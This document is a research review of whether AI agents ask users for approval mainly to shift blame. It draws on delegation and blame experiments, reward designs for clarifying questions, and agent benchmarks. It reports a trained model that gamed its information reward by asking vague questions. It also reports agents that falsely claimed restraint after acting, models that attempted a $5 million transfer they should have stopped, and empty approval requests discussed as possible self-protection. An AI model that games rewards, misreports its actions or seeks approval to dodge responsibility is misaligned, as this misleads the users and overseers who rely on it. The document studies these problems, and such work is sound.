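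Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that blame does not always move so easily. Their 149 participants solved puzzles that could earn money for someone else, and 76 of them could let another participant's answers count instead of their own. When the answer was wrong, raters treated people who had delegated about the same as people who had made the error themselves. One possible reason for the difference from the Zurich game is that these delegates had made an honest mistake, while B had chosen to be unfair. If so, a user who unknowingly approves a bad deletion might draw less blame away from the agent than B drew from A. (The other 73 could delegate to a machine, and there raters did treat those who delegated more leniently after a failure, by 4.43 units on a scale from −40 to 40.)

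People also hand over choices that are merely unpleasant. In experiments that Mary Steffel and two colleagues published in 2016, participants made business decisions, chose hotels and ordered meals. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, they were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when choosing for someone else as when choosing for themselves. It mattered little whether the person they delegated to knew anything about the subject. The World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) explains that participants cared more about whether that person had the authority to take responsibility, and delegated less if they would still be officially accountable for the result. According to the World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016), they also delegated only to people of equal or higher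 status.

*Delegating Decisions*, a follow-up by Steffel and Williams, reports eight experiments on choices that people might regret. The prospect of regretting their own decision directly led participants to delegate, while expecting a poor outcome was not enough on its own.

The user of an AI agent fits this description of a good person to shift responsibility to, because the user is the agent's superior and is officially responsible, even if they know nothing about the folder. We can therefore predict that a model that imitates people will bring unpleasant choices to its user even when the user has nothing to add, though the experiments tested only people.

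### When an AI shares the decision

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines whom people hold responsible when a team makes a mistake and nobody knows which member caused it. In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a team of two at a bank that had handled loan applications badly, for example by discriminating or by lending people more than they could repay. For half of the participants, the second member was an AI system. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale.

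Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague. The gap ranged from 7 points to 13 or 14 (the paper gives two figures for the maximum). In the first study, people who imagined being on the team gave themselves 48 points of responsibility if they worked with an AI and 41 if they worked with a colleague. The effect was similar whether participants judged themselves or someone else, and whether the mistake was falsified financial information or a wrong file number.

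Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, because people see the AI as constrained by its instructions and the human as free to question or overrule it. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for somewhat less than half of the effect in the study that measured it. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and might have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Participants' beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect.

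People can blame the AI more when a story makes clear who decided what. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame and the user's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
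|---|---|---|
| Make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |

This may be the nearest available evidence on approvals. Participants blamed the AI about a third less when the user had specified the hacking, although the AI did the same thing. If a yes to "Shall I hack these accounts?" counts as much as an instruction to hack them, asking the question would be a very effective way to shift blame. The yes probably counts for less, because the idea came from the AI. A yes to "Shall I proceed?" should count for even less, if observers notice that the question never mentioned hacking. Mentioning the AI's developer in the story also led participants to see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause.

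A person who accepts an AI's suggestion keeps most of the blame. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from another person or from GPT-4. Another 633 people could then spend points to punish them. They spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing those who had kept everything without any advice, 4.34 points, a fifth less, on those who had been advised to keep everything, and 6.12 on those who had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment did not differ between human and AI advice, although people who followed an AI seemed more responsible than people who followed a human.

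Blame first assigned to an AI may later shift to people. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 mock jurors in the United States accounts of harm involving generative AI, including a case of data loss, and 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked all the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts.

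### Feeling less responsible than one looks

Faas and colleagues studied the person who has to approve. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. Each time, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and an AI greyed out those it considered unsafe. This left six, four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

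Participants who had only one action to choose from felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to it. They were in effect answering an approval request, since they could only accept or reject what the system offered, and they rejected it in only about 3% of decisions. Participants with two options felt as responsible as those with six. This suggests that "Shall I delete these backups, or do you want to pay for a bigger disk?" might engage an engineer more than "Shall I proceed?" However, Faas and colleagues warn that designers could abuse this by adding an option that nobody would sensibly choose.

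People felt less responsible in the drone task, while participants in the bank studies assigned extra responsibility to the human. This is probably because people in both experiments assigned responsibility to whoever seemed free to choose. Participants in the bank studies didn't know who had done what, and assumed that the human had more freedom than the AI. In the drone task, participants could see that the system had left them almost no freedom. The difference between judging oneself and judging a stranger doesn't explain the results, because the bank effect appeared in both cases.

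An approval request could produce both reactions to the same event. The engineer sees one option, feels that the decision is really the agent's, and doesn't look into it. A manager who later reads the log sees that the agent waited for permission and a human gave it. Blame would then shift to the engineer, even though the decision got no extra care. This is conjecture, since none of these studies measured both points of view on the same incident.

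### Varying the question

Much of the evidence on AI comes from people's reactions to short written stories, and what they say about blame may differ from what they would do to a colleague or to a model they were training. The experiments with real penalties avoid that problem, but none of them had an AI ask a person for approval. None of the studies of either kind varied whether the AI asked before it acted. Nyilasy and colleagues list "approval required" policies among the topics for future research.

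An experiment could use the database example. Every participant would read that the agent deleted the backups and that the company then failed its audit. In one version, the agent never asked. In another, it asked "Shall I proceed?" and the engineer said yes. In a third, it explained what the folder held and that the deletion was final before asking. For each version, half of the participants would read that the engineer knew about the audit, and half that the engineer had joined last month and didn't know about it. With about 150 people in each of the six groups, as in the bank studies, the experiment would need about 900 participants.

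| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| "Shall I proceed?" against no question | How much blame an empty yes takes off the agent |
| The explained question against "Shall I proceed?" | Whether the agent gets credit for informing the user |
| The informed engineer against the new one | Whether observers take account of what the user knew |

Participants should rate the agent, the engineer, the employer and the developer on separate scales, because a single scale forces them to take blame from one party whenever they add it to another. Some should also be able to impose a real penalty, for instance by scoring the agent's work as they would in training. If approval given without understanding the question lowered the agent's penalty as much as informed approval, training on such scores would give agents no reason to explain what they were asking about. Tests on the agents themselves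 would be needed to show whether they respond to that incentive.

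## Training studies and developers' documents: is empty asking rewarded?

Researchers have found that training can teach a model to ask vague or needless questions. In the published cases, the cause was a flaw in how the reward measured information, not blame. The leading developers mostly don't publish how they score an agent's questions, so the evidence comes from their stated aims and from experiments on much smaller models.

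### What developers say about asking

In training, Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces "Claude's choice to pause, rather than to assume". Claude's constitution also favours raising concerns, seeking clarification or declining to proceed over acting on assumptions. But Anthropic recognises that an agent which stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

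Anthropic's constitution gives a reason to be careful with this kind of training. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules, partly because it believes that training even a narrow behaviour often broadly affects how Claude understands itself. For example, it worries that a rule about recommending professional help could teach Claude to care more about "covering myself". Anthropic describes this as its present understanding, so it is a reasoned concern, not an experimental result.

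Rewarding pauses could be a narrow rule of the same sort. If one of the training scenarios is the database migration, and any pause before the deletion counts as a success, "Shall I proceed?" would score as well as the question about contracts and audits, and it takes less work to write. Claude would learn a different lesson if the score depended on what it asked, or if other scenarios rewarded carrying on. Anthropic doesn't specify either in its description, although its stated aim of a balance suggests that at least some scenarios reward carrying on.

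OpenAI's documents lean more towards carrying on without asking. Its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

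OpenAI also publishes sample instructions for companies that build products on its models, and these are more specific:

- OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* has an optional instruction not to ask the human to confirm assumptions. The agent should pick the most reasonable one, proceed, and document it afterwards.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* is concerned with overconfident answers to ambiguous requests. One remedy it suggests is to point out the ambiguity and ask up to three precise questions.
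- OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells the model to ask only if a missing detail would make a real difference to the answer or pose a significant risk. Any question should be narrow.
- OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, which covers the recent GPT-6.2, recommends "reasonable, reversible assumptions" that the model states as it goes. It also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

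The GPT-5.5 wording comes close to the definition of an informative question. The word "reversible" in the GPT-6.2 guidance also matters, because the reason given in the GPT-5 instruction for not asking is that the agent "can always adjust later", which is false of deleted backups. Under the newer advice, the migration agent could name a log file without asking, but it would have to ask before deleting the folder.

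Customers can choose whether to add these instructions, so they are only indirect evidence of what OpenAI rewards in training. They do suggest that its models have erred in both directions. The GPT-6.2 guidance warns against stopping after describing what the model could do, or offering to do work instead of doing it. There would be little need for this warning if models never stopped needlessly.

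### A reward for information, and a way around it

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model only to ask questions. It worked alongside a customer service agent on simulated tasks, such as exchanging a pair of shoes. After each action the agent took in the shop's system, the small model could ask the customer a question or decide that none was needed. Another model played the customer, who had a detailed goal that the agent couldn't see.

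The reward measured how much the exchange helped the small model to guess that goal. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the customer's answer, and $G^*$ the customer's true goal, written out as a text of $L$ tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big].$$

It is positive if the exchange makes the true goal look more likely. If the model asks nothing, the reward is exactly zero.

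In one example, a customer wants to exchange black size 6 sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10, using a particular gift card. The customer has already described the shoes but hasn't mentioned the card. When the model asks whether the customer still wants to proceed with the exchange, the customer says yes and repeats the request, and the reward is −0.05. When it asks how the customer wishes to pay, the customer names the gift card, and the reward is 0.65. A reward of 0.65 means that each token of the true goal became, on average, about 1.9 times as likely. The reward therefore slightly discourages asking the customer to confirm a request they have already made.

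It still had a loophole. In early experiments, the model quickly settled on asking over and over whether the customer had any additional information to provide. The simulated customer was cooperative, and took each such question as a cue to reveal the next part of the goal. The reward depended on what the answer contained, whoever deserved the credit for it, so a vague question to a generous customer scored very well. (Deng and colleagues don't give figures for how often this happened.)

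Those questions were technically informative, because the answers helped. They would be much less informative with real people, who often don't know what the agent is missing. An engineer who has never heard of the backups will say no when asked "Anything else I should know?"

Deng and colleagues closed the loophole by making the simulated customer stricter during training. It answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and gave details only when the question was specific and relevant. A vague question then earned roughly zero reward, so the model could do better by asking a specific question and no worse by not asking at all.

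After this training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2. The agent completed 17.8% of tasks with the model's help, compared with 15.4% when nobody asked questions. This is a small gain on 165 test tasks, though the average over five agents also rose, from 23.6% to 27.3%.

The researchers also tried replacing the information reward with a language model that ranked questions by quality and relevance. This judge was shown the questions but not their results. The resulting model asked 2.9 questions per task. On the airline tasks, which it hadn't trained on, the agent's success rate fell to 8%, compared with 14.3% with no questions. That is a difference of about three tasks out of only 50, but it fits the concern that a grader that looks only at a question may reward it for sounding helpful.

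An information reward also has a drawback, because it gives almost nothing for an authority question with a predictable answer. In one failure that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent upgraded a passenger's cabin without the explicit confirmation the airline's policy required. The passenger had asked for an upgrade, so the agent would have learned little by asking, but it still needed the confirmation. A developer who trained only for information would teach an agent to skip such questions.

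### Checking whether vague questions pay

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, used a different measure of information and checked directly whether vague questions could exploit it. Their reward measures how much the user's reply changes what the agent does next. If $h$ is the conversation up to the question, $o$ the reply, and $a$ the agent's next action, $L$ tokens long, the reward is

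$$r = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log \pi(a \mid h, o) - \log \pi(a \mid h, \varnothing)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the agent takes the action and $\varnothing$ is the text "No information found", which stands in for the reply. This captures half of the definition of an informative question: the answer makes the agent act differently, but not necessarily better.

Kong and colleagues also added a reward for completing the task and a "gate" that adjusts the balance between this reward and the information reward. The agent makes several attempts at each task. If all the attempts score about the same, the task reward can't be used to distinguish good behaviour from bad, so the gate gives the information reward more weight. If the scores differ, the gate reduces that weight.

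They then compared targeted questions, which ask for something specific such as an order number, with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?"

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions, as a share of the tenth of turns with the highest information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions, as a share of the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward for a targeted question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
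| Average information reward for a generic question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Average number of turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. This seems to be partly because the reward tracked response length more closely. When Kong and colleagues compared only questions with similar response lengths, targeted questions earned much more than generic ones with the gate and slightly less without it. So the fault that Deng and colleagues found also occurs in other set-ups. The gate reduced it but didn't remove it, since generic questions still earned a positive reward.

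Neither category covers "Shall I proceed?", and this reward might favour it. Suppose the agent has learned to wait for permission, so it deletes the backups with probability 95% after a yes but only 5% after "No information found". The reward for asking, before dividing by the length of the action, is then $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9, even if the engineer says yes to everything. Kong and colleagues prove that their reward equals the information the reply carries, but the proof compares the reply with an average over the replies the user might have given. A user who always says yes has only one reply, so the reward in the proof would be zero. The reward in the example is above zero because it uses a fixed text instead of that average. Kong and colleagues tried four substitutes for the reply and got similar rewards, but they did not look at approval requests, so nobody knows whether a model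 would learn to ask for approval just to earn the reward.

### Paying a model to ask

Another limitation of information rewards is that a model that never asks questions never learns that asking is rewarded. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this by adding a bonus for asking at the right time. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a model to answer questions about financial tables. A user might ask for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous in ways like this.

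The reward has three parts. The first is for the final answer, which gets a score from 0 to 1 according to how many words it shares with the correct one. The second is for each question the model asks. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is, with and without the user's reply, and the difference in log probability, within limits, counts towards the reward at a weight of 0.3. Freezing the copy stops the measure from drifting as the model changes. The third part is the bonus:

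| | The model asks | The model answers without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

A symmetrical scheme would also give +0.3 for staying silent on a clear request. Li and colleagues reserve the positive bonus for asking about ambiguous requests. They did not test the alternative, but some arithmetic shows what the zero does. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is ambiguous. Asking earns an average bonus of $0.6p - 0.3$, and staying silent earns $-0.3p$, so asking is better when $p$ is above 1/3. With a bonus for justified silence, staying silent would earn $0.3 - 0.6p$, and the threshold would be 1/2. The zero therefore tilts the model towards asking when it is unsure. (This ignores the other two parts of the reward and the way the training algorithm rescales them.)

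A bonus for not asking questions would also be easy to collect. Because 84% of the requests are clear, a model that never asked would receive about 0.2 per request, two-thirds of the maximum. The model already asked no questions after an initial stage of imitating good examples.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed, in a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Asks when the request is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | Average answer score after asking |
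|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.77 |
| Without the bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.73 |
| Without the information reward | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| Answer score only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.66 |

The bonus made the model ask far more often when a request was ambiguous, but also about seven times as often when a request was clear, even though the bonus penalised asking then. If 16% of the test requests were ambiguous, as in the whole dataset, roughly three in five of the requests it asked about were clear. The average score for its answers still rose, from 0.74 without the bonus to 0.80 with it.

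The method doesn't always have this side effect. When Li and colleagues used it on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the model asked questions in response to 81% of the ambiguous requests and only 3% of the clear ones.

The clearest sign of empty asking came from a 3-billion-parameter model. When trained with the bonus but without the information reward, it asked about as often as the fully trained version, but its answers after asking scored close to zero. The bonus for asking at the right moments had taught it to ask, but not to ask useful questions. The effect was much weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model, so it may matter less for the far larger models that companies deploy. Still, a developer who rewards a model for pausing without checking what it learns from the pause takes a similar risk.

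Training can also teach a model to ask less when the person it asks is unreliable, much as it should according to the theory. In one test, Li and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a weaker model that often misstated what it wanted. It replied correctly in only one of the eight cases they checked by hand. A model trained with this user asked questions about 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% for a model trained with the original user.

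### Four requirements for a good question

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask questions about incomplete bug reports before a separate agent tried to fix the bugs. They scored the questions directly because running the agent for every set of questions would have been too expensive. Four requirements each contribute a quarter of the reward. The examples here come from the database migration.

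| Requirement | What it penalises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Questions that the request already answers | "Which server should I move the database to?" |
| Diversity | Stock questions, and several questions about the same thing | "Is there anything else I should know?" |
| Answerability | Questions that the user can't answer | "What was your predecessor thinking when they made these backups?" |
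| Relevance | Questions about things that seldom affect success | "What should I call the log file?" |

The order matters because a set of questions that fails one requirement earns nothing and doesn't go on to the next. Without the first requirement, a model could find out that a build fails with exit code 1, then ask which exit code it returns, and that question would score perfectly on answerability. Without the second, the model could ask the same stock questions about every bug.

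Vijayvargiya and colleagues decided what was relevant by removing different kinds of information from bug reports and checking which omissions were associated with failure. Error details, such as the error message, seemed to matter most. 26% of CLARITI's questions were then about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

On 250 incomplete reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. The agent fixed only three more bugs with CLARITI's questions than with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1. For one bug, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

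When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. Even with the full reward, the original reports answered only about 37% of the questions, though real users might know more or less than their reports contain.

A reward like this would probably discourage "Shall I proceed?" because the question is so generic. But CLARITI asks all its questions before the work starts, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that stop halfway through to request approval.

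### Asking too little and asking emptily

Much of the evidence suggests that language models have the opposite problem and ask too few questions. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) examined a sample of 600 real requests to chatbots and found that more than 23% lacked something important. GPT-4, then a leading model, usually answered such requests directly. It also hedged with long replies that covered many possibilities, and it seldom asked a short clarifying question.

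Herlihy and colleagues suspected that preference training was responsible, but they didn't test this by training a model. The people who rank a model's outputs usually judge a single reply, so they don't see the better answer that a question might have led to. They may also find an attempt at an answer more helpful than a question, even if the attempt is wrong. If Herlihy and colleagues are right, ordinary preference training has tended to discourage questions of all kinds, including empty ones.

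Li and colleagues reported in September 2026 that models still often commit to one reading of an ambiguous request instead of asking what the user meant. However, the models they tested were small and fairly old, and OpenAI's recent guidance shows that developers of larger models now also worry about models stopping needlessly.

A model can ask too few questions and also ask unnecessary ones, because how often it asks and what it asks are separate matters. Out of 1,000 requests, about 160 would be ambiguous. The version of CIGAsk without the bonus would ask questions on about 27 of those and about 30 of the 840 clear ones. That is fewer than 60 questions where 160 were needed, and more than half of them would be about clear requests.

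A clarifying question can also fail because of its wording. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model with no training in clarification responded to a request about the loss carryforward by asking, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

Agents could show a more systematic mixture of asking too little and asking needlessly. If graders dislike interruptions but punish unapproved deletions severely, an agent trained on their scores might guess what the user wants in most situations but ask "Shall I proceed?" before every deletion. A benchmark of ambiguous requests would show that this agent asks too little, but would not detect its empty approval requests. Evidence of under-asking therefore casts doubt on the claim that agents ask too much in general,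 but doesn't rule out defensive questions before risky actions.

### Where blame would have to come in

None of these training experiments gave the model a reason to avoid blame. The simulated users had nothing to lose, and their approval never reduced the penalty for a mistake, so the share of the penalty that remains after approval, in the terms of the earlier theory, was always 1. The models still asked vague or needless questions because the simulated user was too generous, the reward measured the wrong kind of change, or a bonus encouraged asking. An empty question is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that an agent is protecting itself.

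Some rewards do come closer to making questions a way to avoid low scores. In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a medical model to interview simulated patients and scored each turn on eight qualities, including how well it gathered information and how humble it was. A turn that seemed unsafe scored −1 whatever its other merits, and one with seriously faulty reasoning or medical facts scored −0.75. These penalties are sensible for medicine, but they may make a bland question safer than a statement, since a question usually contains no medical claim that could be wrong. A separate reward for the correct diagnosis counters this, because the model eventually has to commit to an answer. A bland question would protect the model from a low score for that turn, but it would not pass responsibility to the patient.

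To test for defensive questions, researchers could train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, but give only one of them a smaller penalty for mistakes that a user had approved. If that copy asked "Shall I proceed?" more often, especially of users who had nothing useful to add, the smaller penalty would be the cause. To test Anthropic's worry about "covering myself", researchers could train a model always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, then count how often it asks for approval in unrelated work, such as moving a database. Nobody appears to have published either experiment.

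## Controlled tests: do agents ask for what matters, and what drives escalation?

In controlled tests, AI agents ask about important facts only slightly more often than unimportant ones. Models differ widely in how readily they hand decisions to a human, and this has little to do with how likely they are to be wrong. Agents might behave this way to protect themselves, because they are bad at judging what they need to know, or because they have picked up a habit of asking. The tests so far cannot distinguish between these explanations.

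### Facts and their twins

Judging whether a question was worth asking is usually hard, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate a question's value. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as rostering nurses, blending candy and planning rides. The agent receives a short request and a set of records, and it can use a *solver*, a program that finds the best plan for a problem written in mathematical form. An operator knows several facts about the day that the records lack or get wrong, and the agent can question the operator before it submits a plan. A judge then scores the plan against the true facts, with a loss of 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that would not work.

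The solver also shows how much each hidden fact matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the planning problem without the fact, $\theta_1$ the problem with it, and $\ell(x, \theta)$ the loss from plan $x$. The *regret* of not knowing the fact is

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell(x, \theta_0),\ \ell(x, \theta_1)\}.$$

The agent picks the plan whose worse case is least bad, and the regret is how much that plan can still lose. If a single plan is best whether or not the fact holds, the regret is 0 and the agent gains nothing by asking. Regret is similar to the value of information, but it is based on the worst case instead of the average, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the fact is. Both measures are 0 for the same facts.

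Each task also contains *twins*. A twin has the same form as a fact that matters but concerns a different object, and its regret is 0. In one task, the agent plans a morning's rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records. A plan that meets the 10:00 deadline is about 35% longer than necessary if the vehicle can stay out until 11:40, and a plan that ignores the 10:00 deadline may not work. The twin is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. It sounds just as important, but the best plan already has vehicle 2 back by then.

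The value of an answer also depends on what else the agent has learned. The operator in this task knows of a 25-minute limit on rides, which the records omit. The limit has a regret of 0 on its own, but 0.141 once the agent knows all the other facts. The regret for vehicle 1's deadline instead falls from 0.353 to 0.007. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if its regret is above 0 in either situation.

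Bad news doesn't always change what an agent should do. In the candy task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend remains the best, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. The true price of maltose lowers the best possible profit from $5,110 to $2,800 and also changes which blend is best, so the agent has reason to ask about it. An agent that asked about whatever sounded alarming would ask about both prices.

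### How well agents aim their questions

Before submitting their first plan, three of the four models learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, hardly asked anything. The operator sometimes volunteered facts, so Tang and colleagues also did a separate count of only the facts that the agent had asked about.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Relevant facts asked about | Twins asked about |
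|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The size of the gap is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once, but all three models that asked regularly tended to ask about relevant facts more often than about twins. This preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks with many named flights, ships or clients. There, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but asked about only 24% of the relevant facts and 21% of the twins. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked about twins slightly more often than about relevant facts.

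When the models had to ask for facts, 58–98% of their first plans were unworkable, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. On the easier tasks, they planned almost perfectly once they knew everything, so their problem was not knowing what to ask. They could have worked out which questions mattered by running the solver with an earlier deadline for each vehicle and seeing whether the plan changed.

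None of this shows that the models were protecting themselves. The judge scored the first plan against the true facts whatever the agent had asked, so asking a question could not reduce the penalty for a mistake. Asking about a twin also did no harm unless it used up one of the operator's 15 messages. The models asked about the wrong things even though they had no blame to shift, so an irrelevant question from an agent at work is poor evidence that it is trying to avoid blame.

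The operator replied only to questions about specific objects, so "Any other constraints?" revealed nothing. This rule closes the loophole Deng and colleagues' small model had found, where asking a generous customer a vague question earned a high reward.

Ask2Decide also shows when a request for approval can be informative. The agent could revise its first plan up to twice if the operator rejected it. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet the share of its plans that were unworkable fell from 98% to 58% after rejections. Submitting a plan and waiting for objections is much like asking "Shall I proceed?", but this operator, unlike the engineer with the old backups, knew the facts and could check whether the plan would work. When 19 well-informed participants played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it.

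### Questions about the wrong thing, or too late

Newer and larger models also misdirect their questions, even when nobody has planted twins. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play 44 users, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. Each user put a task in their own words and often left something out. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, then did the tasks in a web browser and could ask the user up to five questions. Only 24% of their 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted. On average, the models met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions, but only 44% with a user's version. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not close this gap.

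Some of the other questions may have been reasonable authority questions. In one task, an older user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The model MiniMax M3 stopped before sending the offer, and the user gave it the top rating. The automatic checker recorded a failure because the original task was to send the offer. User-requested stops made up 11.2% of the cases in which agents lost points. Scoring only finished tasks can therefore treat respect for the user's authority as needless caution.

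Agents fail to ask necessary questions more often than they ask unnecessary ones. The tasks in *iPrefBench* (2026) leave out some details that an agent can infer from the user's history and others that only the user knows. The best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details it could not infer. Between 60% and 77% of the questions agents did ask were necessary.

A question can also come too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at fixed points in their work. When the agent lacked a clear goal, learning it after 10% of the work raised the chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts from 40% to 78%. Learning it after 70% of the work made no difference. In separate office tasks where agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52 of 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23.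 Their first questions came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent may ask late because it wants the user's approval for work it has already done, or because it noticed the gap only when it got stuck, and the timing alone doesn't show which. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current agents ask.

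### Recognising when to stop

A test that counts only missed questions would give full marks to an agent that asks about everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. For example, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of some legislation, and in the version where the agent should stop, a registry gives the year as 2025. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always stops scores 0, and one that chooses between acting and stopping at random would score at most 25%.

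The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should have acted and stopped in 65.4% of those where it should have stopped. Opus scored 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting. The averages across all models were 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for stopping.

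When they should have stopped, the models did so in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. This is evidence against the idea that training taught agents to seek cover for risky actions, because such agents should stop more often when an action would change something. On pairs where the consequences of acting would be out of proportion to the task, the models passed 46%, about the same as on the benchmark as a whole. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

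This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that these models generally ask for approval before dangerous actions to avoid a penalty. Many of the changes were as minor as sending an email, so a habit of asking specifically before deletions might not show up in the average. Liu and colleagues also counted refusals and clarifying questions together, so their results do not show whether an agent that stopped had anything useful to ask.

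Many of the failures look like carelessness. Some tasks revealed a problem only after the agent had started work. When agents failed to stop on those tasks, they had already seen the warning sign 74% of the time. In one case, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions were contradictory.

The rarest and most suspicious behaviour was taking the action and then saying that it had held back. Agents did this in 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the figure was about one in ten on tasks that involved changing something. A false claim of restraint would help an agent that wanted to avoid blame, but an agent that noticed the problem too late and then described what it should have done would leave the same record.

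The newest models in this test were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping from one generation to the next, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping.

### How sure a model must be before it acts

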